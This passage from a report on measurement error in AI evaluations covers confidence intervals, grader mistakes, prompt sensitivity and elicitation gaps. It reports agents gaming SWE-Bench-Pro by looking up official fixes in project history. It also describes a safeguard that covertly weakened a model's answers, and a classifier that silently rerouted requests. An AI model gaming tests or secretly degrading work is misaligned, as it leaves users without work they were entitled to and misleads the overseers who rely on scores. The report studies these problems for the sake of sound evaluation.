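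When all families have m tasks and any two tasks in a family have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect. In the invented evaluation, m is 5 and ρ is 0.25, so the design effect is 2 and the standard error rises from 4.0 points to 4.0 × √2, or 5.7 points. When families are of equal size, it is quicker to average the scores within each family and divide the standard deviation of the 20 averages by √20, which gives almost the same answer.

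The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, now runs from 37% to 59%. Treating the attempts as independent would have given 44% to 52%, which looks well below the developer's 60% threshold. The table shows what other designs would have achieved with the same B, W and similarity within families.

| Design (invented evaluation) | Attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
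| 20 families, 5 tasks each, 1 attempt per task | 100 | 6.4 points |
| 20 families, 5 tasks each, 5 attempts per task | 500 | 5.7 points |
| 20 families, 5 tasks each, unlimited attempts | Unlimited | 5.5 points |
| 20 families, 10 tasks each, 5 attempts per task | 1,000 | 5.1 points |
| 40 families, 5 tasks each, 5 attempts per task | 1,000 | 4.0 points |
| 100 families, 5 tasks each, 1 attempt per task | 500 | 2.9 points |

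The developer could have halved the error with the same 500 attempts by using 100 families and trying each task once. But writing 80 more families of cyber tasks would cost far more than rerunning existing tasks, which is probably why so many tests have few families and many attempts per task.

The effect of families varies a lot between tests. For Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with several questions on each passage, Miller found that accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew 100 maths problems at a time from a benchmark that makes many versions of each problem by changing details in a template. When the problems came from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from draw to draw. When they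 came from ten templates with ten versions of each, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, but with ten templates it contained the true score only about half the time.

Evaluators should therefore measure the correlation instead of guessing it. Qiu found a correlation of about 0.74 between maths problems from the same template, but only about 0.04 between programming tasks from the same software project.

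With few families, the correlation is hard to estimate and clustered standard errors tend to be too small. In Qiu's maths example, intervals made by resampling whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time when there were ten templates. When programming tasks all came from a single project, the intervals never contained the true score, because there was no second project to compare it with. Qiu suggests estimating the correlation from earlier systems' results on the same benchmark. On the programming benchmark, three earlier systems were nearly as useful as ten for planning a typical new evaluation. However, a correlation measured on one model may not hold for another.

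Twenty families is a small number of clusters, and a standard correction for this replaces 1.96 with 2.09, which moves the top of the interval in the invented evaluation from 59.1% to 59.8%. If the correlation were 0.35 instead of 0.25, the interval would include 60% even without the correction, so the developer should say where the 0.25 came from.

Scaffolds can similarly limit how much adding tasks helps. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied how reliably 22 agent benchmarks rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models had reliabilities of 0.15 to 0.84, because some models do better in one scaffold and some in another. Nine of the benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds each. Even an infinite number of similar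 tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10.

### Comparing two models

A system card often compares a new model with its predecessor. If the models were tested on different tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores. If they were tested on the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract one model's score from the other's on each task and calculate the standard error of the mean difference. This paired comparison is usually more precise because the same tasks tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out.

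Suppose the two models in ISED's example, with 83 and 87 correct answers, took the same 100 questions. If only the higher-scoring model was right on six questions and only the lower-scoring one was right on two, the standard error of the 4-point difference is 2.8 points, compared with 5.0 if the pairing is ignored. The difference could still be due to chance, but pairing makes the test almost twice as sensitive.

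Extra attempts help more in a paired comparison than in a single score because luck makes up more of the variation that remains after pairing. Wang compared thousands of pairs of models and found that luck was usually the larger part of this variation. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems need to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many attempts lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

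Before running a test, an evaluator can work out how many tasks it needs. Miller's formula, for a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, is:

n = 7.85 × (D + W_A/K_A + W_B/K_B) / d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, and D is the variance across tasks of the difference between the models' success rates. W_A and W_B are the variances due to chance in each model's results, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of attempts each model makes per task. The 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)², where 1.960 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.842 to the 80% power. Evaluators can estimate the variances from earlier tests.

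Because d is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many tasks. Miller sets d to 3 points, D to 1/9 and both W terms to zero, gets 969 questions, and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. For the case Miller describes, in which the models' success rates are spread evenly and have a correlation of 0.5, D should be 1/12, which gives 727 questions. With either value, a test of 100 unrelated questions would reliably detect only differences of at least 8 or 9 points. Many dangerous-capability tests are no larger than that. A report of "no significant increase" in a dangerous ability should therefore say how large an increase the test could have detected.

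When a report compares many models, some pairs will also differ by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed published scores for nine models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After a correction for comparing all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. Chandrahas had only the overall scores and so could not run a paired comparison, which might have separated more of the models.

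### Small test sets

The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. Miller recommends this interval for tests with many questions, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many specialised tests are too small for it. They simulated tests with known success rates and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The usual interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests.

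The usual method estimates the standard error from the observed score, and that estimate shrinks to zero as the score approaches 0% or 100%. A model that answers all 20 questions correctly gets an interval from 100% to 100%, even though it could still get other questions wrong.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every true success rate under which the observed score would not be surprising, with the variance calculated separately for each candidate rate. The Bayesian interval initially treats all success rates as equally likely, then updates on the results. After s successes in n trials, this gives a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + n − s, and the interval is its middle 95%. Common statistical software can calculate either interval in a line or two of code.

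For a model that answers 19 of 20 questions correctly, the methods give:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Usual (normal) interval | 85% to 105% |
| Wilson interval | 76% to 99% |
| Bayesian interval | 76% to 99% |

The usual interval includes impossible scores above 100% and leaves out plausible ones between 76% and 85%. If a safeguard had blocked 19 of 20 attacks, a reader would want to know that its true blocking rate could be as low as 76%. A third option, the Clopper–Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

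All three methods in the table assume unrelated questions. For small tests with families, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model that accounted for the families had the right coverage at every size they tried. A rough shortcut for the invented evaluation is to treat the score as if it came from about 78 independent attempts, the number that would give a standard error of 5.7 points. A Wilson interval for 48% of 78 attempts again runs from 37% to 59%. For a score so close to 50%, the shape of the interval matters much less than the small number of families.

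### When the model never succeeds

Safety reports often say that a model never did something in testing. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An evaluator who sees no cases in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. For 99% confidence, the upper bound on the rate is about 4.6/n.

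Medical researchers have long used this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients took part. For an AI test, the equivalent question is whether the grader would detect a harmful answer. If it misses half of them, zero recorded cases in 300 attempts only puts the rate below about 2%.

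The evaluator also has to choose the right number of trials, n. Suppose the model in the invented evaluation had failed all 500 attempts. Using 500 as n gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the success rate, but five attempts at one task are not independent. Using the 100 tasks gives an upper bound of about 3% on the share of similar tasks the model would solve with five attempts at each, but this still assumes that the tasks are unrelated. The most cautious choice is to use the 20 families. The exact calculation then gives an upper bound of about 14% on the share of families in which the model would solve at least one task with the same number of attempts.

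Testing for rare harms takes many trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that getting no harmful answers from 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is good evidence for the lower rate. But the same result is only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%, so it barely helps to tell those apart. Kaur works for a security vendor's research lab, but the arithmetic is easy to check. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million trials without a harmful answer.

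Even a very low upper bound on the failure rate may allow many failures in public use. After 30,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be one in 10,000, which is 100 failures a day for a model that handles a million requests a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict such failures from smaller tests. It estimates each query's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour and studies how the highest probabilities grow as more queries are tried. Its forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested.

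The 3/n bound also assumes that the trials are a random sample of what the model will face after release. This may be nearly true for ordinary use, but attackers search for prompts that work and then repeat them. A related bound covers the chance of a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) extends that bound to tests whose inputs differ from those in deployment. The method works only when the difference is known, and no developer knows in advance which prompts attackers will find. "No harmful answers in 3,000 ordinary requests" is therefore much easier to defend than "a harmful answer rate below 0.1%".

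### Error bars and signs of trouble

A bar extending one standard error on either side of a score covers the true value about 68% of the time, if the bell-curve approximation holds. A 95% interval is nearly twice as wide. For the invented evaluation, the one-standard-error bar would run from 42% to 54%, and the 95% interval from 37% to 59%. Many readers would take either range as firm limits on the true value.

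Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* finds that most AI companies that print error bars use single standard errors, often without a clear label. This can make small differences between models look settled. If two models' results are independent and their one-standard-error bars are equally long and just touch, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. For 95% intervals that just touch, the figure is about 0.6%.

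Arawjo also quotes an Anthropic caption: "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". A bootstrap estimates error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the results. If Anthropic drew only from the attempts at each problem, the bars would show the random variation between attempts but not the uncertainty from the choice of problems. The caption doesn't give the confidence level either.

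A reader can spot several common faults without access to the raw data:

| What the report prints | What may be wrong |
|---|---|
| A standard error equal to √[p(1 − p)/number of attempts], where p is the score, after several attempts per task | The evaluator treated repeated attempts as independent |
| The number of tasks, but not how many share a template, network or type of flaw | The interval may ignore families |
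| Only the spread between repeated runs of the whole test | The error leaves out the choice of tasks |
| An interval that goes above 100% or below 0%, or has no width | The evaluator used the normal approximation on too small a test or too extreme a score |
| "No cases observed", without the number of trials or how testers chose them | The reader cannot calculate a bound or tell what it applies to |
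| "No significant difference", without the smallest difference the test could detect | The test may have been too small to find a worrying change |
| "±3" with no further label | It could be one standard error, a 95% interval or something else |

A report can avoid every fault in the table and still understate its error, because none of these calculations accounts for changes in the prompt or mistakes by the grader.

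## Errors from prompts, machines and graders

The interval in the invented evaluation, from 37% to 59%, accounts for luck and the choice of tasks. It leaves out any error from the wording of the instructions, the machines or the grader, because the developer used the same ones for all 500 attempts.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows how the choice of judging model and instruction wording affects confidence intervals. Three models judged 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared, using five wordings of the judging instructions for each pair. With 2,000 pairs, the usual 95% interval from one judge and one wording contained the average result over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time. It contained that average more often with 100 pairs because the interval was wider. In the paper's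 safety and political examples, the usual standard error was 53% to 70% too small.

### Prompt wording

A language model generates its answer from the exact text it receives, so two prompts that mean the same to a person can lead to different answers. *EvalSafetyGap* cites an early study in which small changes of format moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. For GPT-3.5, the largest spread was 56 points, but the median over 53 tasks was 6.4. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews later work, including a 2024 study of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the prompts also changed how the models ranked. Larger models were not necessarily less sensitive, since the largest Llama 2 chat model varied slightly more than the smallest.

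Much of this sensitivity came from the grading. Many early tests accepted an answer only in a fixed form, or compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 prompts on seven models. Under the rigid scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model graded the answers by meaning, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Results on individual questions were less stable. People checked answers to 300 questions from six benchmarks, and for 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 prompts changed whether the answer was right. These changes largely cancel out in an average over many questions, but they do so less reliably in a test with 20 tasks.

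Messing found a similarly narrow range on MMLU, from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies broke off early. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from about 3% to 70%. Messing excluded that prompt, reasoning that variants must keep the task, the answer format and the amount of reasoning the same. An evaluator who skips this check may measure the effect of a badly written prompt.

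Rewording a task has a larger and less predictable effect on agents, which act through tools over many steps. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave 15 models five paraphrases of each task. Many models were still sensitive to wording, and the newest were generally only modestly better, although most coped well with failed tool calls and renamed data fields. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reports lower success on reworked but equivalent coding tasks in 13 of 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the drop was statistically clear in six. With the same scaffold, Claude Opus's success rate fell by 1.8 points on one benchmark and 6.7 on another.

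Sensitivity has shrunk from tens of points to one or two on question-and-answer tests with sensible grading, and to a few points for agents. But it differs so much between setups that evaluators should measure it in their own setup, using repeated runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 coding runs and found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run they used. If two wordings are compared with one run each, the difference may therefore be mostly chance.

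Suppose the developer in the invented evaluation had tried ten wordings on its previous model, using the same 100 tasks with five attempts at each, and the ten average scores had a standard deviation of 3.6 points. Some of that variation came from luck, and some from wordings that helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The developer uses how much the gap between two wordings varies from task to task to estimate that these two sources alone would produce a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The rest, √(3.6² − 2.0²) or 3.0 points, is the standard uncertainty for using one prompt.

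The figure is realistic for this kind of task. In *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into systems), rewording the instructions changed scores by an average of 3.2 points over 24 comparisons. If the effects of wording follow a bell curve, that implies a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, some of which is due to chance. The figure is still rough, because it comes from only ten wordings. The true value could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 6 points, and the developer has to assume that the new model is as sensitive to wording as the old one.

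The developer could have reduced this uncertainty with little extra work by using a different wording for each of the five attempts at a task. The evaluation would still have taken 500 attempts, but the uncertainty from wording would have fallen to 3.0/√5, or 1.3 points.

### Memory and time limits

An agent usually works inside a container, a sealed-off environment with fixed amounts of memory and time. If the agent exceeds the memory limit even briefly, the system kills the container and the attempt counts as a failure.

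In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026), Anthropic measured how much resource limits affect scores. It ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, under six settings that ranged from strict enforcement of each task's limits to no limits. The share of attempts that failed because of the infrastructure fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 0.5% with no limits, and the success rate rose by 6 points. Up to about three times the specified resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes, and the success rate changed no more than chance would explain. Beyond that, the agent could also use memory-intensive approaches, such as installing large software libraries, which made the test easier. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, where five times the memory raised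 the score by about 1.5 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) removed the memory and time limits from the same 89 tasks. It reports a typical gain of 5 to 10 points, but the gain was 11.9 for GPT-5.2, 9.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and only 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.0. Most of the improvement came from a handful of tasks that kept running out of time. GPT-5.3 scored about one point more than Opus 4.6 with the limits and about two points less without them. Both gaps are well within the sampling error, but removing the limits would have reversed the two models' order in a ranking. Slow model servers and shared network connections also use up an agent's time, so an identical test could give a lower score on busier machines.

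Evaluators can estimate this error by rerunning some tasks with generous limits and recording how each failed attempt ended. Terminal-Bench used a similar method for version 4.0 to choose limits high enough not to affect the scores, and every task now allows eight hours. Its new numbering scheme also shows which scores are comparable. Evaluators have to rerun the models after a change in resources or tasks, but only need to regrade the old runs if the grader changes.

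Tight limits on memory and time usually lower a score, which makes a dangerous ability look weaker than it is. A report should therefore state the limits and the share of attempts that crashed or timed out. In the invented evaluation, the developer allowed plenty of memory and time and found no crashes or timeouts, so it adds no uncertainty for this source.

### Mistakes by the grader

A grader can pass an attempt that failed or fail one that succeeded. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it passes, and its specificity is the share of real failures that it fails. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

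Suppose this grader marks a model that really succeeds 30% of the time. It passes 90% of the successes, which adds 27 points to the score, and wrongly passes 30% of the failures, which adds another 21. The raw score is 48%, as in the invented evaluation, but 18 points too high. An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can work backwards:

true rate = (raw score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

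If a grader passes 90% of real successes and fails 70% of real failures, a measured success rate of 48% implies a true rate of (0.48 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1), or 30%. The same grader would score a model too low if its true rate were above 75%, because wrongly failed successes would then outnumber wrongly passed failures. When a behaviour is rare, most grading errors are false positives. If a model never does something harmful but the grader wrongly reports harm in 2% of its answers, the report will show a rate of 2%.

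In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the error rates by having people mark a sample, and this adds uncertainty:

standard error = √[S² + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

S is the standard error of the raw score and θ is the corrected rate. The specificity q₀ is estimated from m₀ real failures that people checked, and the sensitivity q₁ from m₁ real successes checked the same way. With 100 of each in the example, uncertainty in q₀ and q₁ alone gives a standard error of 5.6 points. Dividing by 0.60 also makes the sampling error two thirds larger. The correction is still worth making because, in Lee and colleagues' simulations of this grader, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except near the point where the two kinds of mistake cancel.

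People who have marked a sample by hand could also ignore the model grader and report the success rate in that sample. Lee and colleagues tried seven model graders on comparisons between chatbots, and none was accurate enough to make the corrected score more precise than the success rate from the hand-marked sample. One of the seven was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

The denominator in the correction, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. As J approaches zero, the corrected score becomes very unstable. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also warns against measuring a grader's mistakes on one model and applying the correction to another. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, its J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In Fiedler's case study, sharing one correction between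 models made the better one look clearly worse. A system card that compares a new model with its predecessor therefore needs human-checked answers from both, and should report J with an interval for each.

Choosing a different grader, or giving the same one different instructions, also changes the score. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in a benchmark's scores to some graders being more lenient than others, when each answer gets one grader and one attempt. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), replacing a detailed marking scheme with a one-sentence instruction lowered a grader's agreement with the correct labels by 4.8 to 6.5 points, whereas changing its temperature changed agreement by at most 0.6 points. The size of the effect of changing the instructions depended on the grader and on the model whose answers it marked, and on hard questions the direction did too. *Prompt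 Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares 50 grading prompts and finds no feature of the wording that consistently makes graders agree more. Since evaluators cannot copy a prompt and assume it will work, they have to check their own grader's marks against people's.

In the invented evaluation, people recheck 100 of the 500 attempts, chosen at random, and find two false passes and two false fails. Because the checked attempts are a random sample of the scored ones, a simpler correction is to add the average difference between the human and automatic verdicts to the raw score. The mistakes cancel, so the score stays at 48%. Each difference is −1 for a false pass, +1 for a false fail and 0 for the other 96 attempts, which gives a standard deviation of √(4/100), or 0.20. The standard uncertainty for the grader is the standard error of the average difference, 0.20/√100, or 2.0 points. The grader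 could still be biased, since a bias of up to about four points either way would fit the results. Lee and colleagues add that this simpler correction can be biased if the checked sample has a different success rate from the test, as an old set of marked answers might.

### Cheating and faulty tasks

A grader can correctly mark an answer as working even when the answer is weak evidence of the model's ability. SWE-Bench-Pro tests whether models can fix bugs in real software projects. Gupta and colleagues found that its public version includes each project's later history, where a model can look up the official fix with an ordinary command. They removed that history, left the code unchanged, and ran the models again.

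| Model | Score with later history | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Grok 4.2 | 51.6% | 51.0% |

The leak helped the models that tend to read a project's history as they work. It made Qwen3-Coder Next look as good as Opus 4.6, when it was about seven points worse. Whether or not this counts as cheating, the first column overstates how well three of the four models fix bugs.

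Searching transcripts for cheating usually finds only part of it. Gupta and colleagues confirmed that Opus 4.6 had opened the official fix in 4.7% of tasks, but the model could also have learned the answer from nearby changes or from comments about them. Its score fell by 6.9 points without access to the history of changes, and this drop is a better estimate of the full effect of cheating.

Faulty tasks can raise or lower a score. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, because an earlier study had found mistakes in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. Accuracy was much higher on the sound tasks. Terminal-Bench fixed 19 tasks for its version 4.0 and removed eight, two of them because their solutions were public. If five of the 100 tasks in the invented evaluation had been impossible to pass, the 240 successes would have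 come from 475 attempts at passable tasks, and the score would have been 50.5%. In a test of dangerous abilities, impossible tasks make a model look safer by lowering its score.

It is better to correct the score for either kind of error than to widen the interval. An interval such as "±5 points" implies that the true score is as likely to be higher as lower, but an evaluator who has found leaked answers knows that the measured score is too high. The report should print the uncorrected score beside the corrected one, and the interval should cover only the doubt about the size of the correction. In the invented evaluation, the people who rechecked the 100 attempts also looked at how the model had succeeded, and would have marked any success from a leaked answer as a false pass. The 2.0 points therefore cover cheating that a careful reader would notice.

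### Separating the sources

When an evaluator changes the wording, the grader and the tasks together, nobody can tell which of them moved the score. The remedy is a small pilot in which every task meets every wording and every grader, with a few repeats. Statisticians have used this design since the 1970s under the name of generalizability theory. As *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains, it asks how far a score from one set of conditions carries over to others that the evaluator would have accepted just as readily. The evaluator splits the variance in the pilot by source, usually with a mixed model, and then predicts the error of any larger design:

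variance of the score = B/n + P/v + G/g + further terms

As before, B is the variance between tasks and n is the number of tasks. P is the variance between wordings and G is the variance between graders. The evaluator averages over v wordings and g graders. The other terms cover chance and interactions, such as a grader that is harsh only on certain tasks. Since n does not appear under P or G, adding tasks does not reduce those two parts.

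Messing applied this method to AILuminate, a safety benchmark that uses models to grade whether answers are acceptable, and to MMLU, which has an answer key. The main sources of variance differed greatly between the two benchmarks.

| Source | Share on AILuminate | Share on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 21% | 80% |
| Grader's general leniency | 44% | No grader |
| Grader's reaction to particular answers | 17% | No grader |
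| Grader's reaction to the prompt's wording | 12% | No grader |
| Prompt wording otherwise | Under 1% | 3% |

On MMLU, adding questions would reduce the standard error most. On AILuminate, using three graders and three prompt wordings would roughly halve the standard error at nine times the original cost. Using five wordings, three graders and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

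For agents, Messing treats the scaffold as part of the prompt. Across 17 models and six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, differences in the fit between model and scaffold produced a standard deviation of 3.5 points in scores. The published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When the intervals included variation from the scaffold, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

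*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that a pilot with one run per combination cannot distinguish luck from a grader's reaction to one system's answer to one question, so that study uses three runs. A grader that gives every model five extra points doesn't change their ranking, so an evaluator who only wants to rank models can ignore the error. But a safety report has to count it, because five points could carry a model across a capability threshold. Agreement between graders doesn't show that they are right. Three lenient graders will agree with one another, and only the human-checked sample can reveal their leniency.

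### The average prompt or the best one

For ordinary use, the average over prompts is the right figure to report because people phrase the same request in many ways. A test of whether a model gives safe advice about drug doses, for example, should reflect that range of phrasings. If the prompts resemble what users write, the uncertainty from wording is the standard deviation of the scores across prompts divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

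Someone who wants to misuse a model can try many wordings and keep whichever works best, so the average result across wordings understates what that person could achieve. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's statement that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior".

However, the highest score in a test of several prompts is partly due to luck. In the invented pilot, the ten scores had a standard deviation of 3.6 points, and the highest of ten such scores will on average be 5.5 points above their mean. Real differences between wordings had a standard deviation of only 3.0 points, so on new tasks the best prompt should score only about 3.8 points above the mean. Evaluators can avoid this exaggeration by choosing the best prompt on half of the task families and reporting its score on the other half.

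## The gap between tested and possible performance

Choosing the best of ten wordings would probably add about 3.8 points to the score in the invented evaluation. An attacker could also write a better scaffold, let the model work for longer or train it on similar tasks. The elicitation gap includes all the gains from these methods.

Unlike sampling error, the gap nearly always makes a score too low, and repetition doesn't reduce it. Another 500 attempts with a poor scaffold would only give a more precise estimate of the model's performance with that scaffold. The size of the gap also depends on how hard the best attacker will try, which nobody can observe before release. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, argues that a claim about a model's abilities that omits the prompts and tools is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

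### Better tools and bigger budgets

*Frontier Lag* credits an early account of the problem to the safety organisation Apollo Research, which observed in 2024 that models that fail a task often succeed once testers give them tools and a scaffold. A bigger inference budget made less difference then than it does now. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, many models soon stopped improving because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes.

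AISI dates the change to November 2025. AISI and Irregular each reran some of their private cyber tasks with much higher limits than usual, 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular (in each turn, the model acts and sees the result). Recent models made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% on simulated company and industrial networks when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get these gains, so even an unskilled attacker could benefit.

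*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in other fields. It tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Each model ran every task ten times, and in half of those runs it received feedback on whether its answers were correct. When a transcript grew too long, the scaffold replaced the older parts with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and on most benchmarks the run counted as a success if any answer was correct.

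| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software bugs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
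| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and McFadyen and colleagues report it as 11.7 ± 11.0, so the gain must have varied greatly between models. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. The Decoder's summary of AISI's results puts the gain on software tasks at about 25% when the budget rises from one million to ten million tokens. A developer would have missed all of that gain by testing at one million tokens, but very little of it by testing at seven million.

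Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five benchmarks, by between 6.4 and 17.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9.3 points without it. Hackers usually get such feedback because they can see whether an attack has worked, but someone following a model's advice on a long laboratory procedure may not find out for weeks whether it worked.

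Spending more on a run doesn't always improve the result. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with the budget. On BOTS v1, which tests the investigation of security incidents, the more expensive runs did not necessarily do better, and the extra money often paid for further searches after the agent had missed the key clue. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found negligible gains for one model even on Cybench. An evaluator therefore can't measure the gain on one model or test and add it to another's score.

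McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually scored higher and solved harder tasks at large budgets. A test with a fixed, modest budget may therefore underestimate newer models more than older ones, and a system card that uses such a test to compare a model with its predecessor may understate the improvement.

Testers' methods also improve after a model's release. In 2024, the standard scaffold for FrontierMath allowed 100,000 tokens. By 2025, one million was common, and McFadyen and colleagues used ten million. A score from launch day can thus become an underestimate even if the model does not change, so a report should give the test date along with the token budget and scaffold.

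### Missing training and hidden safeguards

Testers who use only prompts and tools will miss any ability that further training would bring out. Fine-tuning, training a finished model a little more for a particular purpose, can teach it a skill or remove its tendency to refuse. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are public. For a closed model, an attacker would need to steal the weights or get harmful training through the developer's fine-tuning service.

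Safeguards lower scores too. When a model openly refuses, a grader can count the refusals, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra's score on laboratory questions. A safeguard that makes answers worse without an open refusal is much harder to correct for.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that, according to the system card, would identify "requests targeting frontier LLM development" and "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic apologised within days and promised to make the safeguard visible. Its revised system card describes a replacement that passes such requests to an Opus model.

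The original safeguard could have misled anyone who used Fable 5 to test how well AI can do AI research. Even someone who had read the system card carefully and knew about the safeguard could not have told whether a poor answer came from a weak model or from the safeguard. Asking more questions would not have settled this, because the safeguard applied to the whole subject of the test.

A system can also pass requests to another model unnoticed. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) describes how users in July thought Fable 5 had become less capable. An outside benchmarking firm found that the model's weights had not changed, but a classifier, a program that screens requests, was quietly sending the hardest tasks to the older Opus 4.8.

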